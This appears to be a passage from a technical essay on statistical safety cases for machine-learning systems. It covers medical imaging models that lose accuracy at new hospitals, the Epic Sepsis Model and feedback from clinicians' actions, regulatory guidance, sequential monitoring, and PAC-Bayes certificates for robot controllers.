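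The last two rows of the table show that pooling the hospitals' images can inflate the AUC. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking the pooled images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained at each hospital alone. Much of its pooled AUC of 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. A held-out bound on the pooled data would have been valid for that mixture but misleading about performance at either hospital.

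Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It could do this without the metal tokens that radiographers place on patients to mark left and right, which differ between hospitals. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its origin with at least 95% certainty.

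### Tumour slides from a fifth hospital

*WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, includes a similar test for pathology called Camelyon17. The task is to decide whether a small patch cut from a lymph-node slide contains tumour, as half the patches do. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. In *WILDS* (2020), networks trained on patches from three of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from those hospitals and 70.3% of patches from the fifth.

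The first test used 33,560 patches, so Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 would put the error at no more than 7.5%. The error at the fifth hospital was 29.7%. The 7.5% bound would be hard to defend even at the original hospitals, because the test patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches and so provide little evidence about the error on a new patient's slide.

The drop to 70.3% is probably larger than a typical hospital would see. The benchmark's designers picked the fifth hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive. Accuracy at the fourth hospital was 84.9%, although they had used that hospital to choose the training settings. Moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the drop was not only because the slides were harder to read. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied widely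 between training runs that differed only in their random starting point (standard deviation 6.4 points), and the training and validation data did not reliably show which run would transfer well.

### Current models

Pathology software now often uses a foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled slides that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train a small classifier on the embeddings. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 of these models on Camelyon images. A vote among the nearest embeddings identified tumour status with a class-averaged accuracy of 93–99% and the hospital with 91–100%.

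To find out whether the tissue signal or the hospital signal was stronger, they compared each image's distance to the nearest images of the same tissue type from other hospitals with its distance to the nearest images of the opposite type from the same hospital. In seven of the 20 models, the typical image was closer to the opposite type from its own hospital. The hospital signal was at least as strong as the tissue signal for 9% of images in the best model and 99% in the worst.

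Differences between medical centres' images can cause wrong diagnoses. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined cancer types that a nearest-neighbour classifier confused, using images from five centres. For one model, more than 95% of the closest neighbours with the wrong label came from the same centre as the misread image, compared with 20% expected by chance. Further training can reduce the effect. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports better robustness scores across hospitals for every model tested, although tissue classes were separated slightly less well. Those scores measure how the embeddings are arranged, so a safety case would still need an error rate.

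Chest X-ray models have improved a great deal since 2018. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system trained on images from one Bangkok hospital, drawn from a collection of 874,858. Its mean AUC over nine conditions was 0.994 on new cases from that hospital and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals across Thailand. Although 0.970 is high, the average chance of ranking a case without the condition above one with it rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3.0%. Three of the six authors work for the company that sells the system.

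Losses on this scale or larger are common. *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection challenge* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by at least 0.1 in AUC. One exception is *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), in which every entry scored higher on the outside hospital's images, though there were only 79 images and they showed a different mix of conditions.

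### An upper limit on the error at the new hospital

A bound for hospital A can be extended to hospital B by adding an allowance for the difference between them. Each hospital is represented by a probability distribution over images paired with their correct labels. The total variation distance TV between A and B is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

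"The model gets this pair wrong" is one such event. Its probability is the true error R_A at hospital A and R_B at hospital B. These cannot differ by more than the largest difference over all events, so

R_B ≤ R_A + TV.

Nobody can compute TV exactly for X-rays, but a network that recognises hospitals gives a lower limit on it. Take the event "the network attributes this image to B". At hospital B, its probability is the network's true-positive rate. At hospital A, it is one minus the true-negative rate. The difference between the two cannot exceed TV, so

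TV ≥ true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1.

For a model moved from Mount Sinai to NIH, the rates from Zech and colleagues give 0.9995 + 0.9998 − 1, or about 0.999. The lower ends of their 95% intervals give 0.998. If the model's error at Mount Sinai were certified at no more than 5%, the transferred bound would allow an error of about 105% at NIH, which is vacuous. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH.

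The inequality is this weak because it uses no information about the model except its error at A. It therefore has to hold even for a program that recognises which hospital an image came from and classifies every Mount Sinai image correctly and every NIH image incorrectly. A network trained on X-rays is unlikely to behave in such an extreme way, though the experiment with unequal prevalence produced a mild version of this behaviour.

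A model may still work well at hospital B when the bound is vacuous, because total variation distance (TV) counts every difference between the hospitals. Some of these differences, such as the shape of a metal token, may not affect the diagnosis. The safety case depends on how much more often the model errs at B, and measuring that requires labelled cases from B. Some bounds, including some for robot controllers, allow for a shift up to a set limit, but they guarantee nothing when that limit is close to 1.

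The inequality also holds for embeddings, since they are the final classifier's only input. A foundation model that discarded all information about the hospital could therefore make the distance much smaller. But with two hospitals, an average recognition rate of 91%, the lowest that Grisi and colleagues found, would still imply a distance of at least 0.82. For the allowance to stay within five percentage points, no possible detector could identify the hospital correctly more than 52.5% of the time on average. Engineers can show that one detector stays within this limit, but not that every possible detector would, so this test can rule out a transferred bound but cannot establish one.

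### Scanners, patients, prevalence and labels

A single distance hides what has changed. It helps to write the overall error in terms of the prevalence π, the share of patients who have the disease:

error = π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

If only the prevalence π changes, limits on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate remain valid, but a limit on the overall error does not. At its screening threshold, the Mount Sinai network had an overall error of 38% at its own hospital, and 48% of its alarms were correct. With the same two rates and NIH's prevalence of 1.2%, the error would be 56% and only 2% of alarms would be correct. The total variation distance would equal the difference in prevalence, 0.33, even though the network would classify each kind of image as well as before.

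A new scanner or staining process changes how the same disease looks, so it can invalidate the limits on both rates, and the direction is hard to predict. *NeuroPlast* (2026) describes a pneumonia model trained on children in Guangzhou and tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. On those images, its sensitivity was 99.4% but its specificity was only 59.4%. A skin-cancer model moved from Vienna to Barcelona instead missed more melanomas, as its sensitivity to them fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. Equipment and patients both changed in these tests, so it is unclear which caused the errors. The shift can also occur within one hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network identified which of the two departments each image came from without error.

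A model's miss rate depends on the mix of patients because some forms of a disease are harder to see. Hahlbohm and colleagues tested a model for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, at a hospital in Dresden. The model missed none of 136 clots in the central arteries, 55 of 303 in medium-sized branches and 45 of 72 in the smallest branches, or about 20% overall. If the rate for each group carried over to a hospital where half the patients had clots in medium-sized branches and half in the smallest, the model would miss about 40%. When the rates do carry over, engineers can bound the miss rate for each group separately and weight the bounds by the local mix, as they can with types of pedestrian.

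Labelling practice determines what counts as an error. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one behind the NIH labels. Moving a model between such hospitals can change its measured error even if its answers stay the same. In Dresden, the model raised 17 apparent false alarms, but a second review found real clots in five and was inconclusive for two. The true false-alarm rate was therefore closer to 2% than to the measured 3.2%. The researchers rechecked only 30 randomly chosen negative scans, so clots that both the radiologist and the model had missed could have gone unnoticed. A hospital detector cannot reveal a labelling shift because its only input is images.

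### Several images of one patient

Medical datasets often contain several images of the same person, which breaks the independence assumption even if nothing else changes. The Mount Sinai test set had 8,388 images from roughly 2,600 patients. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's allowance is 1.3 percentage points if every image counts as independent, and 2.4 points if each patient counts as one case, as with SMIRK's encounters. For a claim about new slides from Camelyon17's fifth hospital, the 85,054 patches count as ten cases, and the allowance is 39 points.

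Splitting a patient's images between training and testing makes the test less reliable, because a model can score well by remembering patients from training. Zech and colleagues kept each NIH and Mount Sinai patient's images in a single group. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (2026) reports that its earlier training code divided images into overlapping patches before splitting them, so parts of one lesion could appear on both sides of the split. The study therefore does not use its old internal results to measure how much accuracy the model lost at the second hospital.

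### The York argument for retinal diagnosis

The University of York, which developed the method behind SMIRK's safety case, has also worked on medical diagnosis. *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli) describes building a safety case for a system that diagnoses eye disease and recommends referrals. Picardi and Habli wanted a reusable argument that would clarify the clinical context as well as the model's performance. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) refines this argument.

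The top claim in this pattern is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context. Verification results directly support this claim. The pattern also includes the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data and the test data as context. Each of these items, and the verification evidence, needs its own argument that it can be trusted.

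Suppose a retinal model must miss at most 5% of patients who need urgent referral at a named group of clinics. A bound on the miss rate, calculated from held-out patients, would belong with the verification results. The claim that these patients represent those clinics would belong in the argument about the test data, because the data have to match the description of the operating environment. If another clinic adopts the model, the bound remains correct for the original clinics, but the safety case needs a new argument that the test data represent the new clinic's patients.

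In an example from Picardi and colleagues, a system reads scans from UK hospitals. They require data from all four models of MRI machine in use, and accept as evidence that the training set contains scans from all four. This can be weak evidence, because one scan from each model would meet the requirement. A generalisation bound needs test scans from the four models in the same proportions as in practice, or a separate test sample for each model.

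Their process also requires an independent team to fill the verification set with difficult and rare cases. A bound for ordinary patients would therefore need a separate random sample, as with Kaindl and Kramer's edge cases.

### How many local patients a hospital needs

A hospital can avoid the transfer problem by testing the model on its own patients. It has to fix the model and the threshold before testing, draw patients at random or take them consecutively, count each patient once, and have specialists diagnose each patient without seeing the model's output. An ordinary held-out bound then applies to each of sensitivity and specificity. The table below gives exact binomial limits at δ = 0.05.

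| Patients with the disease | Sensitivity is at least, if the model misses none | Sensitivity is at least, if it misses 10% | Consecutive patients needed at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90.5% | 76.1% | 600 |
| 100 | 97.0% | 83.6% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 88.3% | 20,000 |

The same limits apply to specificity if the first column counts patients without the disease. These patients are usually easy to find, so sensitivity determines how many patients the test needs. In Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals had a 95% interval of 21.7–24.4% for specificity and 86.5–99.9% for sensitivity. The sensitivity interval is wider because only 39 images were positive, while 3,768 were negative. It is also too favourable, because Zech and colleagues had set the threshold on the same images to reach 95% sensitivity. A hospital that wants to adjust the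 threshold should do so on patients who are not in the test.

Small samples can still reveal large failures. Thirty melanomas would have been enough to show the skin-cancer model's failure in Barcelona, because it would have missed about 24 of them.

Searching the archive for known cases is faster than waiting for new ones. The Dresden study used 511 patients with a clot and 527 without, which gave 95% intervals of 77–84% for sensitivity and 95–98% for specificity. A hospital can choose the two groups separately, but it should not use the overall accuracy as a forecast, because the proportion of future patients with a clot will be different. Archived cases can also overstate the model's performance. Hahlbohm and colleagues found their positive cases through radiologists' reports and excluded ambiguous reports, so the test mostly lacked clots that radiologists had overlooked or were unsure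 about, which are probably the hardest to detect.

If the local result is poor, the hospital can retrain the model on some of its own cases, as the extra Camelyon17 slide suggests, and test the new version on patients whose data it has not yet used.

A manufacturer might prefer to test at many hospitals and claim that the model works everywhere. Each hospital then counts as one test case. If the Thai system had met a fixed standard at all 13 hospitals, and these were a random sample of future customers, up to 21% of new hospitals could still fall short at δ = 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 hospitals without a failure. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered tested on any outside data.

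Local validation also becomes outdated. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (2026) distinguishes tests on later patients, other places, other devices and other populations, and warns that passing one does not support claims about the others. A hospital that replaces its scanner needs a new sample from the new scanner, and if a model changes how clinicians act, its earlier test results may no longer apply.

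## A sepsis warning model whose use changes its own data

An early-warning model is meant to make clinicians act, and their actions change the outcomes and records used in any later test of the model. The Epic Sepsis Model is an example of how this affects the evidence for a safety case. In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model is part of Epic Systems' medical record software, which runs in more than half of US hospitals. The model gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100, typically every 15 minutes, and alerts clinicians when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

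### The first version

Epic built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It is a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of factors such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication into a probability. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reported 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals. One of the researchers worked for Epic.

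Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a much less favourable test in 2021, which the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Its AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62–0.64).

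Sampling error cannot explain the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. If Epic had tested the model on 405,000 fresh encounters, Hoeffding's inequality would have put the margin of error on a measured error rate at only 0.2 percentage points, at δ = 0.05. Singh traced the gap to the labels. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition of sepsis had little clinical use.

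Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic also argued that they had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before deployment. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This figure is more relevant to a safety case than the AUC, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 alerts.

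### Clues from clinicians' own orders

The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score rose, and the model warned the doctor about a condition the doctor already suspected. In Colorado, the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, a common check for sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that measured this effect in 77,000 patients. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, little better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture.

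A held-out bound on errors over the whole stay could be valid for future patients without supporting the claim that the model warns clinicians in time. The definition of an error has to include timing, for instance by counting a case as detected only if the alert comes before the clinician's first order.

Timing also determined the results at two emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset. It reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for alerts up to six hours before onset, but its calculation counts 1,703 patients with sepsis as not having it because their alerts fell outside those six hours. If these patients count as misses, the model caught 550 of 5,433 cases, or 10.1%.

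### The revised version

In 2022, Epic released a revised version that combines many decision trees and can be adjusted by hospitals to their own past patients. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic also adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition, under which a patient has sepsis if organ function deteriorates around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers who work from records usually treat orders for cultures and antibiotics as evidence that an infection was suspected.

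Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, and the revised version did better at all four. Its AUC was still 0.80–0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians' first relevant order, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold.

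The 60% also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a complete blood count, when Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model would have given a usable warning for only about 42% of all cases there.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the revised version at three Boston-area hospitals while it ran in silent mode, with its scores hidden from clinicians. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged the model by each patient's highest score. But clinicians receive alerts one at a time and need to know whether sepsis is likely soon. When the researchers instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts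 for every true one.

| Evaluation | Version | Scores counted | AUC | Share of alerts followed by sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | First | Whole stay | 0.73 | 44% |
| University of Michigan, 2021 | First | Before clinicians intervened | 0.63 | 12% |
| University of Michigan, 2024 | First | Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | Not given |
| Wong and colleagues | First | Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
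| Wong and colleagues | Revised | Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised | Highest score per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised | Hour by hour | 0.62 | 4% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the definition of sepsis varies. In Colorado, where the label came from diagnosis codes, 18% of hospitalisations involved sepsis. The share was 7% in Michigan's 2021 study and about 3% in Boston.

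### When a successful alert looks like a false alarm

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it concerns. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the subject, includes both self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions. The theory, which dates from 2020, replaces the single fixed distribution D behind ordinary generalisation bounds with D(θ), the distribution that arises when people use model θ. The error that matters after release is then

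R(θ) = probability that θ errs on an example drawn from D(θ).

A test before release draws its examples from the distribution under the old practice. It therefore bounds the model's error under that practice rather than its error once in use, and a larger test does not fix this.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without the model. The model raises an alert for 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. Clinicians respond promptly and prevent 30 of the 60 cases.

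| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 60 of 150 (40%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Patients without an alert who stay free of sepsis | 810 of 850 (95%) | 810 of 850 (95%) |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns, but it appears to have become worse because 30 successful alerts now count as false alarms. If clinicians had prevented all 60 cases, every alert would have counted as a false alarm.

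Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive corrections for this effect. The share of alerts that would have come true without the model is

observed share + (fall in the overall sepsis rate caused by the model) / (share of patients with an alert).

In the example, this is 0.20 + 0.03/0.15 = 0.40, the correct figure. The fall of 0.03 is the hard part to estimate. A before-and-after comparison works only if nothing else has changed at the hospital. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much the treatment reduces the risk, then multiply by the change in how many patients receive it. Their method requires data on every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and no one can test whether a factor is missing.

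The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the alerts lead clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics for 30 patients whose organ problems have another cause. A researcher working from the records would label these patients as septic, and 60 of the 150 alerts would again appear correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced their labels like this. They are somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed the same after the hospitals introduced the revised version. But in this example the rate also stays at 100 in 1,000, although 60 patients have changed labels. Their stronger argument is that all four systems had already used alerts from the first version, so the switch probably changed clinicians' behaviour less than a completely new alert would have.

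Retraining on the new data can make matters worse. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of sepsis without early treatment and 20% with it, and the hospital sets its alert threshold at 30%. A model that predicts 40% triggers early treatment, so only 20% of the group develop sepsis in the new data. After retraining, the model predicts 20%, the alerts stop, and the risk returns to 40%. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged, and no such model exists in this example. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends predicting the outcome under a specified treatment. A model of the risk without early treatment would keep predicting 40%, but training it requires data from randomised trials or the same kind of adjustment that Ansari and colleagues need.

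Clinical records also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Singh notes that billing for sepsis differs between services and hospitals, so a new coding policy could suddenly change a model's measured error. Faster blood counts from a laboratory would change which patients receive a usable score from the revised version. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* mentions an analysis by the news outlet STAT in which the predictive value of Epic's algorithm dropped significantly over time.

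### From prediction error to patient harm

Even a correct bound on the model's error would support only part of a claim about patient safety. An alert helps a patient if the patient is developing sepsis, nobody has begun treatment, a clinician acts on the alert, and earlier treatment improves the outcome. In the 2021 Michigan data, 183 patients met the first two conditions. If clinicians acted on half of the alerts, and earlier antibiotics lowered the risk of death by four percentage points, the model would prevent about four deaths. If tired clinicians acted on only one alert in ten, it would prevent fewer than one, although its prediction error would be the same. Checking all 6,971 alerts at ten minutes each would also take about 1,160 hours of staff time that could not be spent on other patients.

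Hospitals can reduce the workload by muting further alerts for a patient for several hours, as Wong and colleagues recommend. In Boston, however, a simulated eight-hour mute lowered the hour-by-hour AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms silenced useful later alerts. The safety case therefore has to cover the muting rule along with the model.

A model with a higher AUC can also produce worse results when staff have limited capacity, as *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) finds in an analysis of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. One reason this can happen is that the AUC measures how well the model ranks all patients, while a team that can see ten patients a shift depends only on which patients are ranked highest.

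A randomised trial can test every step from alert to outcome. Wong and colleagues cite one that examined whether alerting emergency clinicians and pharmacists led to earlier antibiotics. Their own study was not designed to measure any effect on deaths.

### What medical device regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not ask for a theoretical bound. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025) lets a manufacturer obtain approval for future updates in advance. The plan has to describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application for each one. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance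 on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A second document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), released as a draft in January 2025, covers the whole life of a device. It recommends testing before release on data independent of the training data, with confidence intervals and separate results for groups of patients. This is essentially the evidence behind a held-out bound. The draft also encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after release. The final version is on the FDA's B-list, the lower tier of its guidance priorities, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was again among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, so these documents do not automatically apply to every hospital's sepsis model.

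In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires developers to provide clinical evidence before release and systematically collect performance data afterwards. The AI Act is due to add requirements on data quality, accuracy and monitoring for high-risk medical software. Developers of systems that keep learning must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Neither law sets a maximum error rate for a sepsis model.

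These approaches require separate evidence for each locally tuned copy of the model. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's revised version. If each organisation tuned its own copy and computed a bound at δ = 0.05, about five of the 95 bounds could be wrong. A change control plan could require a silent period after each tuning, so that the new version's alerts could not affect the labels used to test it.

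### Monitoring with a guarantee over time

A hospital that computes a new bound every week has the same problem as a team that repeats its test after every round of Kaindl and Kramer's procedure. It cannot divide δ equally among the checks, because their number has no limit, but it can give the k-th check the confidence parameter

δₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These values add up to at most δ however many checks there are, so by the union bound all the weekly bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. With 5,200 labelled cases by week 52 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's allowance rises moderately, from 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points.

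The guarantee does not need the i.i.d. assumption, so it still holds under drift and feedback. It uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences, in which each case can have its own error probability, which may depend on everything that happened before. However, the guarantee bounds only the average error probability over past cases. Like Waymo's pooled crash rate, this average changes slowly after a recent deterioration.

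The hospital can detect a deterioration by keeping a running score. Suppose the claim in the safety case is that at most 2% of patients without an alert develop sepsis, and the hospital wants to know if the rate reaches 4%. The score starts at 1. Each time a patient without an alert develops sepsis, the score doubles (0.04/0.02), and each time one does not, it is multiplied by about 0.98 (0.96/0.98). While the claim is true, the score does not grow on average, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check the score after every patient, indefinitely, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the rate is 4% from the start, the score typically reaches 20 after about 380 patients.

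After a long period of good performance, the score is very small and recovers slowly. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps the score at 1 or above, so it reacts faster to a late change, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. With an alarm level of 10,000, false alarms come at least 10,000 patients apart on average, and a rise to 4% takes roughly 1,200 patients to detect.

The share of patients without an alert who develop sepsis is worth monitoring because successful alerts do not change it, as the example of 1,000 patients showed. Ansari and colleagues prove this on the assumption that the model influences care only through its alerts. The assumption fails if clinicians are reassured by the absence of an alert, or if false alarms keep them away from other patients. Ordinary CUSUM charts are less suitable for monitoring the share of patients with an alert who develop sepsis. Ansari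 and colleagues point out that existing versions either lose power as clinicians come to trust the model, or work only if the treatment is new.

All these methods depend on labels that the model has not influenced. Automatic labels based on orders for cultures and antibiotics miss patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who matter most in a safety case. The hospital would need doctors who cannot see the model's scores to review a random sample of records, including those of patients who had no alert. It could also withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and observe their outcomes. This would give labels unaffected by the alerts, but Ansari and colleagues note that it becomes ethically difficult once clinicians rely on them.

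Labels can also arrive late. If a model predicts death within 30 days and the hospital admits 100 patients a day, about 3,000 more patients will arrive before the first patient's 30 days are up. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring a substitute outcome that is known sooner, such as survival to five days. The guarantee then applies to five-day survival, so the hospital needs separate evidence that the model's errors on the two outcomes rise and fall together.

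## Robot controllers certified for unseen environments

A hospital can monitor a sepsis model after release and withdraw it if it gets worse, but the maker of a household robot needs a figure for its performance before it enters a home it has never seen. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) adapted PAC-Bayes bounds to this problem and tested a certified controller on a real drone.

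### One environment counts as one example

A controller, or policy, turns sensor readings into commands. Majumdar and colleagues treat a whole environment, such as a field of obstacles or an object on a table, as one example. The robot runs once in each environment, and each run has a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The PAC-Bayes bound for randomised networks then applies with environments in place of images and policies in place of networks. It gives an upper limit on the average failure rate over new environments from the same source, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments.

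This choice avoids counting video frames as independent cases, because a run with hundreds of correlated sensor readings still counts as one case. The theorem doesn't require a simple model of the robot's motion, only the value of the cost function for each run. But the developers must be able to run any policy in any training environment, which usually requires a simulator.

In one simulated example, a ground robot drove for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders and steered away from those its depth sensor detected. The algorithm learned a probability distribution over 50 steering rules. With 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the certified upper bound on the collision rate was 17.8% with 100 training environments and 12.1% with 1,000. The true rate was about 9% in both cases.

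To estimate the true collision rate, Majumdar and colleagues ran the robot in 100,000 further environments. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to that test alone gives an upper bound of 9.3% on the collision rate of the 1,000-environment controller, at δ = 0.01. A simulated run took about 0.01 seconds, so the test would take about 17 minutes. When many environments can be tested this quickly, a held-out bound is tighter than the certificate, and it can cover a single fixed controller instead of one that picks its steering rule at random. The certificate is more useful when environments are scarce, for example when each one is a scan of a real building.

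### Tests in hardware

Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, obtained tighter certificates by learning the prior from human demonstrations. For a robot arm that picks up mugs, an hour of demonstrations gave a prior that succeeded 83.3% of the time in simulation. The second stage of training used 500 new environments and adjusted a distribution over only ten numbers, which limited how far it could move from the prior. The table shows results from both papers, all at δ = 0.01.

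| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Success in simulation | Success in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 | 88.6% | Not reported | 18 of 20 |
| Grasping varied objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% | Not tested |
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 |
| Pushing boxes, easier version | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 |
| Pushing boxes, harder version | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 |
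| Crossing a furnished room | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | Not tested |

The drone flew at two metres per second through a netted area with cylindrical obstacles. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer on the ground calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. Because the drone had no obstacle sensor, the test checked its steering but not its perception.

Twenty flights are also too few to confirm a guarantee of 88.6%. With two failures, the exact binomial lower limit on the success rate at δ = 0.05 is only 71.7%. Confirming the guarantee by flying would take 25 flights without a failure, or well over a thousand if one flight in ten failed. The certified limit on the failure rate, 11.4%, is itself high for a safety case, since a drone that flew such a course every minute could crash about seven times an hour without exceeding it.

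The real arm pushed boxes less reliably than the simulated one, and in two of the three sets of trials on the easier version its success rate fell below the guaranteed 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect images from the real depth camera and small differences in how the boxes moved were the cause. The sample is too small to show that the true rate was below the guarantee, but the certificate did not cover the real arm anyway, because all the training environments came from the simulator.

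The count of 500 mug environments also overstates the evidence about new mug designs. Ren and colleagues started with 50 designs, split them into three sets for demonstration, training and testing, and rescaled them at random to produce more. If the split was even, about 17 designs produced all 500 training environments, so n is about 17 for a claim about new designs. Even if a controller succeeded on all 17 designs in a held-out test, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 24% at δ = 0.01.

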